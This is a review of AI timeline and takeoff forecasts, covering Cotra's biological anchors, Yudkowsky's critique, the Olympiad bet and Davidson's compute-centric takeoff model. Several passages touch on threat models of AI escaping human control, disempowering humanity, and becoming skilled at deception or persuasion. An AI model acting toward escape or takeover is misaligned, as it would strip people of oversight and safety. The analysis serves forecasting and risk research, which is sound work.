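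Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before humans lost control to AI, according to a comment Kokotajlo later added to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. This was partly because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so they could affect the economy in the months or years before much better systems replaced them. Kokotajlo's argument establishes that either event could come first. His claim in the comment that loss of control would probably come first is harder to support, since there are also many ways for an AI to be useful before it is dangerous. He answers that an AI able to automate 30% of human tasks, enough to speed up growth, might already be able to do the few that matter for taking control.

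Davidson's main conclusion holds even if Kokotajlo is right. Davidson asks whether output could grow by 30% a year, and it could do so under the control of AI systems that kept building factories. If losing control ended the economy instead, his estimate would have to fall, but a one-in-five chance of such a catastrophe before growth took off would only reduce it from 28% to about 23%.

The objection matters far more to anyone who uses economic growth as a warning sign. Nordhaus's tests may give good reason to doubt that output will explode before 2040, but they justify feeling safe until then only if growth would speed up before people lost control. If Kokotajlo is right, a funder who waited for growth to speed up could act too late.

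## The 2021–2022 dispute over extrapolating compute

In December 2021, a year after Kokotajlo objected to judging AI by its effect on economic output, Yudkowsky objected to using computation to predict when it would arrive. This set off a long argument about Cotra's report, mostly over whether her median of 2050 was too late. A smaller part was about whether AI would improve smoothly. Yudkowsky's best point there was that new methods do more than reduce the computation that old ones need, which weakens the case for smooth trends but doesn't show that AI will arrive suddenly.

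### The case against comparing computers with brains

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote an imaginary dialogue. In it he argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, a stranger on the internet in 2006 and "OpenPhil" in 2020, and tells them all much the same thing. As a plain argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computation people can afford, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge.
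2. Only affordable computation follows a trend that anybody can plot.
3. The human brain can't supply the missing numbers, because brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one figure doesn't limit the other.
4. New methods will change how much computation AGI takes, by amounts and at times that nobody can predict.
5. People have been making forecasts of this kind for decades, and the forecasts have failed.

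His argument is about dates. He concludes that Cotra should have discarded her estimate instead of putting wide margins around it, and that people without inside knowledge should plan on at most two years' warning.

Yudkowsky is confident that AGI could need less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so whatever the brain does in a moment of perception takes at most about 100 sequential steps. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of operations at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and a fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one much more easily than the reverse.

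Yudkowsky argues that comparing the brain's computation with a computer's is worth little by making the same comparison for electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems better for computation only because we know less about how they use it.

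Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take electricity seriously if AI reliably improved with more of it, and if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation roughly fits this pattern. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrelevance, but it establishes only a loose connection between computation and AI abilities. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which otherwise praises her work, expresses doubt that such a wide range should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

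### Methods that change what computation can buy

Yudkowsky's fourth premise also challenges continuity. In Cotra's model, better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. If that were their only effect, he argues, a team with only the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep.

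His other example is the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict people's film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. At the time, nobody had a standard way to improve a model by putting much more computation into it. A modern engineer would ask why the team didn't spend the same computation on one bigger model.

Effective compute can't describe a change like that. Suppose an old method never scores above 60 on some test, however much computation it gets, and a new method reaches 80. No finite multiplier can express how much more efficient the new method is. This is a problem for input continuity because algorithmic progress is no longer a smooth trend, and for capability continuity because steady spending might produce very little improvement for years and then a great deal.

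In the comments, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that the computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so forecasters should focus mostly on computation. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, and that a new algorithm extends the range. On this view, researchers find the next algorithm soon after they have enough computation to run it, so progress still follows computation. Vanessa Kosoy asked why performance should follow a single smooth curve across such different algorithms, and the replies didn't settle the question.

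Christiano used chess to compare the contributions of software and hardware. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation by a factor of well over a thousand, so by this measure hardware mattered far more. But he added that software matters more for a team trying to reach the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't make use of the computation they would need. Forecasting AGI is more like the 2015 question, since it concerns a level that nobody has reached. The chess evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky more than the 1995 comparison suggests.

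An unpredictable improvement can still be gradual, however. Yudkowsky's example of a possible next step is the *mixture of experts*, a technique for training smaller networks separately and combining them, which he imagines engineers perfecting over time. Such a change could make a forecast for 2050 wrong and still produce a long series of slightly better systems.

The essay comes closest to discussing sudden progress in a passage about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In about 2004, Kurzweil was forecasting human-level AI in the 2020s, followed by decades of computing improving at its old rate. Yudkowsky asked him why the rate wouldn't change once AIs were thinking thousands of times faster than the engineers who had set it. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of the faster research. Yudkowsky's point about AI feedback is a strong objection to extending a trend beyond human-level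 AI. Cotra's calculation stops at about that point, so the objection affects her dates only if weaker systems speed up research earlier.

Christiano's test appears only once in the essay, and Yudkowsky gives it to Humbali, a character who defends Open Philanthropy badly. Humbali says that anyone unsure about an early date should move towards OpenPhil's picture of the future, in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles over one. Cotra's model makes no such prediction, so Humbali has mistaken a view about takeoff for part of a forecast of dates. Yudkowsky doesn't address this mistake and answers only Humbali's claim that being less certain means expecting AGI later. He argues that a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away has spread the probability very thinly, but must also be very confident, at about 99%, that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

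### A bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's main reply was that the report doesn't depend on TAI coming from one enormous network trained with today's methods. Cotra had estimated when that route would become affordable, and reasoned that by then somebody would take it or find a cheaper one, which could bring TAI sooner.

Yudkowsky suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would plateau not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar would probably work, given decades of further innovation. Whether the Bio Anchors estimate is a bound depends on this question, but neither essay discusses it at length. In 2026, Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that scaling had mostly kept working and that no change of paradigm had arrived.

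Even the evolution anchor may not give a safe upper limit. In *Biological anchors external review*, Lin points out that nobody knows how to describe a set of possible designs that contains one capable of AGI and is small enough to search. Without such a set, as much computation as evolution used might not be enough.

The report itself also complicates Karnofsky's defence. Cotra agreed that her method tends to overstate the wait, because it ignores cheaper routes. But she thought other problems, such as missing training data, pushed the other way, and she asked readers to treat the result as "a rough central estimate". A central estimate is what Yudkowsky was attacking. Karnofsky's use of the model is more modest and easier to defend. In his earlier essay on bounding timelines, Karnofsky gave his own probabilities and the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning:

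| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges allow dates much earlier than Cotra's. Karnofsky also accepted that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. Yudkowsky's imaginary OpenPhil complains that he can't call an estimate meaningless and also say that its date is too late. Yudkowsky grants that this is partly fair and separates the two claims: the method tells us very little, and his own view of AI happens to imply an earlier date. He declined to give a median but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

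Karnofsky expected AI to develop gradually. He imagined narrow tools becoming useful, attracting money and data, and slowly taking over broader work, with no single training run that changed everything. He also thought the report understated the chance of TAI by 2036, because profitable AI could attract investment that speeds up research. But the bound doesn't depend on these expectations.

### What past failures count for

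Yudkowsky emphasized Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule, since its median of 2050 was exactly thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that several people who had studied the report had medians of fifteen years or less.

Matthew Barnett tested the rule by fitting a line to past forecasts of when AI would arrive, but the fit was poor. After he removed forecasts later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years away. The rule therefore shows little more than that people tend to answer "a few decades". Karnofsky thought this had been a good answer for several decades if AI was going to arrive around mid-century.

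Moravec's forecast is the main example cited of a failed extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's account, Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, and expected strong AI to follow around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Christiano thought this was probably a misreading. He found that Moravec's book predicted the necessary power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. A commenter quoted another passage that puts human equivalence forty years after 1988. On that reading, the forecast is for 2028 and hasn't failed yet.

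Even if Yudkowsky read Moravec correctly, the example doesn't support an earlier date than Cotra's. As Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors*, Moravec's mistake on that reading was to expect AI too soon, while Yudkowsky thought Cotra expected it too late. A new paradigm might need more computation than the old one, as deep learning did. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge accumulates, so the most efficient known way to build a mind should need less computation over time. In 1960 the most efficient way might have been to rerun evolution, and he estimated that the discovery of *gradient descent*, which trains a network by many small corrections, had already cut the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. The requirement may plausibly fall, but his argument doesn't establish how fast, and predicting a date depends on that.

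### How much rests on a few inputs

One of Alexander's objections was a parody in which a Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and lengths were doubling roughly every 18 years. By Alexander's deliberately rough figures, ships would need nearly eleven more doublings, so space travel would begin in 2052. The scientist extrapolates a quantity that is easy to measure and fails to anticipate rockets.

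Alexander also thought Cotra could reply that understanding and computation can partly replace each other. A team that knows nothing about minds could in principle rerun evolution, and everything it learns reduces the computation it needs. He was impressed by Shulman's argument, and by comparisons suggesting that nature usually beats human engineers by only a few orders of magnitude. He concluded, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". The report's dates were close to what he already believed, and he saw few decisions that would change if Yudkowsky were right.

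He also tried the model with his own settings, including slower growth in budgets and chip performance but faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but his changes partly offset each other. If every error shifted the date in the same direction, the median would move much further.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that the model is mostly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. If chips keep improving for long enough, any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, even the amount needed to rerun evolution. In nostalgebraist's figures, the chance of TAI by 2100 is 78% with Cotra's forecast for chips, 52% if they improve nearly a thousandfold and then stop, and 34% if they don't improve at all. One reader found nothing suspicious in this, because the report spreads the computation TAI might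 need over about 20 orders of magnitude, so three more orders of magnitude should add about 15 percentage points.

The reader was right about the arithmetic, but it largely confirms nostalgebraist's description, since the probability does depend mainly on how many orders of magnitude people can cross. The argument is weaker for the median date than for 2100. In the earlier calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, chips improve about 250-fold between 2025 and 2045, budgets grow by the same factor, and algorithms save a factor of about 180. Moore's law therefore accounts for only about a third of the total gain in orders of magnitude. Later in the century, chips matter more because budgets and algorithms reach Cotra's limits sooner.

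In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework but changed its inputs. He thought algorithms were improving much faster than she had assumed, and that AI could match the brain with less computation than the brain uses.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's version of the model | Hobbhahn's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
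| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| Running cost compared with a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 10% chance of TAI by | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 |

Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident, because it treats the rates of progress as single fixed values. In the medium-horizon calculation without a limit on algorithmic progress, a forecaster who thinks halving times of one year and two years are equally likely should expect the crossing in either 2036 or 2043, but a single value in between would give neither date. Greater uncertainty would raise the chance of very early and very late arrival, but wouldn't by itself make the median earlier. Hobbhahn's own forecast is later than that of his version of the model, partly because he allowed for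 wars, pandemics and other disruptions.

All but two of these criticisms concern when TAI will arrive. Hobbhahn wanted growth rates that could change over time, so that inputs could speed up or stall. He also criticized the model for leaving out AI's potential to speed up its own development, such as by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation in a neural network. Both omissions make progress before TAI look smoother than it might be.

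### Takeoff and the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in the autumn of 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky's essay on Cotra's report. They disagreed largely about how often a small group can get far ahead. In the essay, Yudkowsky uses the term "Thielian secrets", after the investor Peter Thiel, for things a few researchers know before the evidence is enough to convince everybody else. If important secrets are common in AI, one group could leap ahead with little warning. Christiano expects that somebody will already have built a slightly worse version of whatever that group builds.

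Christiano's chess comparison suggests how large a leap might be. A team that brought twenty years of software progress back to 1995 could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the computation. If budgets double every six months, as Cotra forecast for the early 2020s, a competitor could make up a factor of 50 in under three years. Relying only on cheaper chips, it would need about fourteen years. But this comparison again covers only the computation needed to reach the 1995 standard. The team could also have played at a level that no competitor could have reached by buying more computation.

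Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction that they disagreed on and could check soon. They chose whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. The question was a reasonable test because someone who expects smooth progress should be more willing to rule out a big surprise.

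In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that the other man had. Someone who had considered their views equally credible should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, a modest gain from a single question.

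The result is stronger evidence about when AI would reach gold than about whether progress would be sudden. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. So a slightly weaker system came first, as Christiano's view predicts, although both came sooner than he expected. The methods changed more than the scores. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days, whereas the 2025 systems worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

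### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median date for TAI forward from about 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), she put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly all remote work, including scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build the rest. In her example, human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, but only one year if AI made them ten times as fast.

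The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. She had expected TAI to need practice at learning unfamiliar skills efficiently, with a long wait for feedback on each attempt. A system that writes code and runs experiments could be useful without that ability, since its work would resemble its training. She therefore gave separate weight to the possibility of reaching TAI by enlarging models like GPT-3, which get feedback about once per subjective second. Her short-horizon anchor had covered waits from one second to about a thousand, with a midpoint of around 32 seconds, so training with a one-second horizon needs about a thirtieth of the computation required at that midpoint.

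Her other reasons for earlier dates took less explaining:

- Useful AI would attract money and speed up research, so spending and algorithms might improve faster than their past trends.
- Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and she had seen no major counterexample.
- Progress on some benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, had been faster than forecasters predicted.
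- A dollar had bought more computation in 2020 than her report assumed.

Two developments pointed to a later date for TAI. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products that people relied on, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. New research had also found that the most efficient training uses more data per parameter than her formula assumed. Her model sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter means more total computation. One reader was puzzled that a discovery about efficient training could push the forecast later, and thought it a poor reason to expect TAI later. The result shows how much her method depends on the comparison with the brain.

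In the new forecast, the chance of TAI grows by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the following decade. Cotra explained that budgets were growing quickly from a low base and couldn't keep doing so for long unless TAI arrived. The change in pace therefore comes from her forecast of inputs and isn't evidence of a jump in what AI can do.

She addressed jumps separately, saying she didn't expect researchers to stumble on a core of general intelligence that suddenly made AI far more capable. When a reader suggested that the ability to automate AI research might be such a core, she answered that coding models already helped with small parts of the work and would gradually take over larger ones, perhaps quite rapidly.

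Most of her reasons concern only the date, but the tenfold speed-up also implies a much faster takeoff, with a decade of work done in a year. Another reader doubted that the gain would be so large, because many experiments have to wait for computing power no matter how many researchers there are. Her update did not settle how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the research itself, or how much a shortage of chips would slow that research.

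## The 2023 takeoff model that made continuity explicit

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added AI feedback to Cotra's framework to address questions that her update had left open. His central estimate is that about three years will pass between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, and that AGI will arrive around 2043. He explicitly assumes that AI abilities rise smoothly with training computation and better algorithms, so his model shows how short a takeoff can be without any jump.

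Open Philanthropy published the summary in June 2023, but Davidson had released a public draft in January 2023, and the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, describes the largest training run "as of July 2022". Reading an early version was reportedly one of Cotra's reasons for moving her median to 2040, so her estimate and Davidson's of 2043 aren't independent.

### Counting tasks instead of output

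Davidson measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate", with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so diagnosing a plumbing leak counts but turning the wrench to fix it doesn't.

"Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year if it tried hard. However capable the AI is, automating a task also requires enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it.

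In the model, takeoff starts when AI can automate 20% of tasks and ends when it can automate 100%. A starting point of 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the economy might already be transformed. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for labour, so automating a fifth of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The percentages suit an economic model, but nobody can measure them directly, so the forecast is hard to check.

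### How the loop works

The model starts with the most powerful training run at a given moment:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms compared with those of 2020. Because the three quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add up. The rest of the Full Takeoff Model, as Davidson calls it, repeats a cycle:

1. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform. In the central case, 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ FLOP for all of them.
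2. AI takes over those tasks in three activities, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as producing goods and services, hardware research and software research.
3. Higher output pays for more chips, while faster research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better.
4. Effective compute rises, and AI can perform more tasks.

For partial automation, the model sets the bottleneck parameter ρ to −0.5, as in Davidson's 2021 exchange with Benjamin Jones. Once people have moved to the remaining tasks, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f), and by up to 1/(1 − f)³ if AI labour is practically unlimited.

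Equipment limits the gains too. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines would raise world output only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research needs computation for experiments, so a shortage of computation could slow progress in the same way.

Davidson estimates from past data that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles. Doubling cumulative spending on software research yields only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

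In the model, investment speeds up when the world "wakes up" to AI's value, at 6% automation. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. The growth rate of spending changes abruptly, but spending never jumps, so input continuity holds. Capability continuity follows from the first step of the cycle. Davidson puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level at about 6%, where "substantial" means a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

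### Estimating the distance from 20% to 100%

How long takeoff lasts depends heavily on the *effective compute gap*, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs). He finds anything from one to eight OOMs plausible, because the evidence is indirect:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Suggested gap |
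|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing systems | AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would still fall short of 20% of tasks | Under 9 OOMs |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute, and crossing the gap might take two more such improvements | About 5 OOMs |
| Language benchmarks | Projections show models mastering some tests about 4 OOMs before others, and real jobs vary more | Over 4 OOMs |
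| Horizon length | Some tasks may need feedback after seconds, and others after months | Over 5 OOMs |
| Human brain size | A slightly larger brain goes with a slightly higher IQ | About 2 OOMs |
| Redesigning jobs | Automating part of a job may be nearly as hard as automating all of it | Smaller |

The brain-size estimate shows how speculative this is. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10% increases, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large needs about ten times as much training data, which makes the training run a hundred times larger, a gap of two OOMs.

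The weakness is that AI doesn't have to be equally good at everything. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI may become useful for many jobs while it is still very bad at others, which would widen the gap.

Practical difficulties with partial automation could narrow the gap. An AI that turns an outline into a presentation saves little work if a person must first spend hours formatting the outline. Companies might then get little from AI until it could do the whole job. Davidson gave this substantial weight, but it makes AI look less capable at the start of takeoff, when many businesses would have strong reasons to change how they work.

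### Crossing four orders of magnitude by hand

Davidson expects that, without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year after the world wakes up to AI's potential. Growth would fall to about 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing a gap of four OOMs would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. At the initial growth rates in Cotra's report, about 0.36 OOMs a year, it would take about 11 years.

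If AI speeds up progress by the minimum amount, 1/(1 − f), and each OOM automates another 20% of tasks, then progress at 20% automation is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI. At 80%, it is five times as fast.

| Part of the gap | Tasks AI can automate | OOMs a year | Years at constant speed | Years with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 20% to 40% | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
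| Second OOM | 40% to 60% | 0.8 to 1.25 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third OOM | 60% to 80% | 1.25 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth OOM | 80% to 100% | 2.5 and rising | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 100% | | 8 | 3.2 |

Abilities rise continuously throughout, but takeoff shrinks from eight years to just over three. Halfway through the shorter takeoff, AI can automate only about 43% of tasks, and the last fifth of tasks takes ten weeks to automate.

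This calculation simplifies by applying the speed-up to spending as well as research, and by using a formula that gives infinite speed at 100%. The resulting takeoff is still shorter by a factor of 2.5, about the same as in Davidson's full simulations.

The last row also shows why progress along a smooth curve might still feel abrupt. Large training runs can take months, so if progress reaches several orders of magnitude a year, developers could release one model that automates 80% of tasks and find that its immediate successor automates nearly all of them. Systems between the two would be possible, but developers might not have time to train them or learn from using them.

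### What the simulations found

With Davidson's central inputs, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years from human investment alone and five years with AI feedback. Epoch AI explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff in those simulations is close to three years.

The median is shorter partly because Davidson rejected parameter combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. If AGI is fairly easy to train, a very wide gap would put the 20% level below what existing systems had reached. Removing those cases lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. In some simulations, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began.

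| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated takeoff | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Takeoff if AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's own view of takeoff | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |
| Simulated date of full automation | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |

All the takeoff figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. The 10³¹ row uses a more optimistic range, centred on 10³¹, for the computation AGI needs. Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated one because he allowed for sudden advances and practical delays.

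The 2043 date depends on Cotra's estimates of how much computation is enough to train AGI. With the same estimates, her own model would put AGI in 2053. Davidson got an earlier date by including help from weaker AI, larger training budgets and the option of letting a trained model think for longer. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that by the time anyone could train AGI, the world would have enough chips to run trillions of copies of it, so there would be plenty of computation for longer thinking.

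A wider gap makes takeoff slower but can make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP in either case, a wider gap means that useful AI needs less computation, so it arrives earlier and has more time to speed up the remaining work.

The simulations also track world output, assuming that AI is put to use without delay. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for output is 8.4 years. It falls to 2.4 years two years before, and to 0.7 years one year before. On a single path joining these medians, output falls just short of doubling in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. That narrowly counts as fast by Christiano's test, but the medians come from different simulations.

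The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call the result "pretty fast" and point out that "no discontinuities are baked into the model". The most useful lesson of the work is that takeoff can be fast even if progress is continuous, and this doesn't depend on the exact gap or date. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument that weaker systems come first should still consider a takeoff of a year or two. But the result isn't evidence that progress will be continuous, because Davidson assumed continuity from the start.

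### Abilities can outrun their effects

Davidson's three-year estimate is for *capability takeoff*, or how quickly AI becomes able to do the work. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly AI changes the world. He guessed that AI under human control would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, because workers would resist, regulators would intervene, and people would hesitate to let machines make important decisions.

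Impact could also come later and more suddenly. A company might keep its best systems for its own research because improving the next model seemed more valuable than selling the current one. It could then release far more capable AI all at once. AI that escaped human control could also ignore the rules that had limited its use. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy.

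This addresses part of Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by economic output. The model's smooth output curve isn't evidence that AI's impact will be continuous, because the model leaves out delays that could make the impact discontinuous. Its capability measure also can't show when AI becomes good at deception or persuasion, and those skills may matter more for control than the share of jobs AI can do.

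### A gap that may be too small, or irrelevant

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer of the draft called the project valuable but compared it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. The reviewer thought Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Some of Davidson's evidence measured how much computation it takes to go from weak to excellent in one field. In Go, for example, *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that one to three orders of magnitude of computation separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world.

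AI had already surpassed every human at Go when it could barely begin many other jobs, so the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs matters more than the distance between a bad and a good Go player. The reviewer also objected that Davidson averaged several estimates that were actually lower limits. If the gap is at least two orders of magnitude by one argument and at least five by another, it is at least five. In the hand calculation, doubling the gap to eight orders of magnitude would double the takeoff time to 6.4 years.

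The reviewer still expected takeoff to be faster than Davidson did, because a new method might make the gap irrelevant. One candidate was *chain of thought*, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer saw this as a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture, and thought another such trick might quickly bring AI to human level.

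A second example quantifies Yudkowsky's complaint about effective compute. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, outperforms an older design called the LSTM by a margin that grows with the size of the training run. On the reviewer's figures, its advantage would be about 150 times larger at 10³⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴. A model that treats better software as a fixed multiplier would not capture this growth. The example is strong evidence for faster progress but weaker evidence for a jump, because the advantage grows smoothly with scale.

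The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see whether it would have predicted the following decade. The test would be imperfect because Davidson chose some inputs to fit those years, but a failure would have been informative. Davidson allowed for sudden advances by adding about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. He made this adjustment by judgement, outside the model, which cannot represent a new method that replaces the old ones.

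### Why the order of the tasks matters

The model needs a computation requirement for every level of automation, including those below 20%. A later critic examined its code and found that a fixed formula derives them all from two numbers: the requirement for AGI and the gap. The formula has a strange consequence. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged:

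| Tasks AI can perform | Davidson's central case | Hardest tasks a thousand times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 10% | 1 × 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 20% | 10³² FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |

In the model, making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones about twelve times easier. People therefore recognise AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, and investment accelerates earlier. When the critic rewrote the formula to keep the difficulty of the easy tasks fixed, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks are spread out above 20%, they are probably spread out below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but learning that the hardest tasks are harder than expected needn't change estimates for the easy ones.

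The length of takeoff also depends on how the tasks above 20% are spread across the OOMs. In the hand calculation, each OOM added the same share of tasks. If the first OOM instead takes AI from 20% to 80% and the remaining three cover the last fifth, takeoff lasts 1.6 years. If the first three OOMs only take AI from 20% to 40% and the fourth covers the rest, it lasts 4.8 years. The gap and the initial growth rate are the same in both cases, and neither contains a jump.

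The critic also doubted whether a slower takeoff brings AGI forward. In the model it does, if only the gap changes. But in reality, takeoff might be slow because AI is difficult to fit into existing work, and the same difficulty could stop it from helping with research, which would delay AGI. This is a good reason to treat Davidson's result as a property of his model until somebody shows that the real causes of a slow takeoff are independent of one another.

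### Software that improves itself

In his 2023 report, Davidson also thought AGI would lead to far more capable systems within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. He supported this with several rough calculations, including one in which a training run of 10³² FLOP takes four months. A tenth of the same chips could then run about 100 million AI researchers, each using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. In 2022 it took perhaps 40,000 researcher-years to double the efficiency of AI software. Even if the next doubling were a hundred times harder, 100 million researchers would do the necessary work in about two weeks.

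Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. With a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI research the chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At Davidson's 2023 value of 1.25 for r, this multiplier is about 0.87, so progress accelerates. If r were 0.8, the multiplier would be about 1.19 and progress would slow.

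This is the same kind of growth as in Roodman's equation, but software, rather than the whole economy, drives it. If r stayed at 1.25 and the first doubling took a month, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight months. Real software has limits, so the explosion would have to stop at some point.

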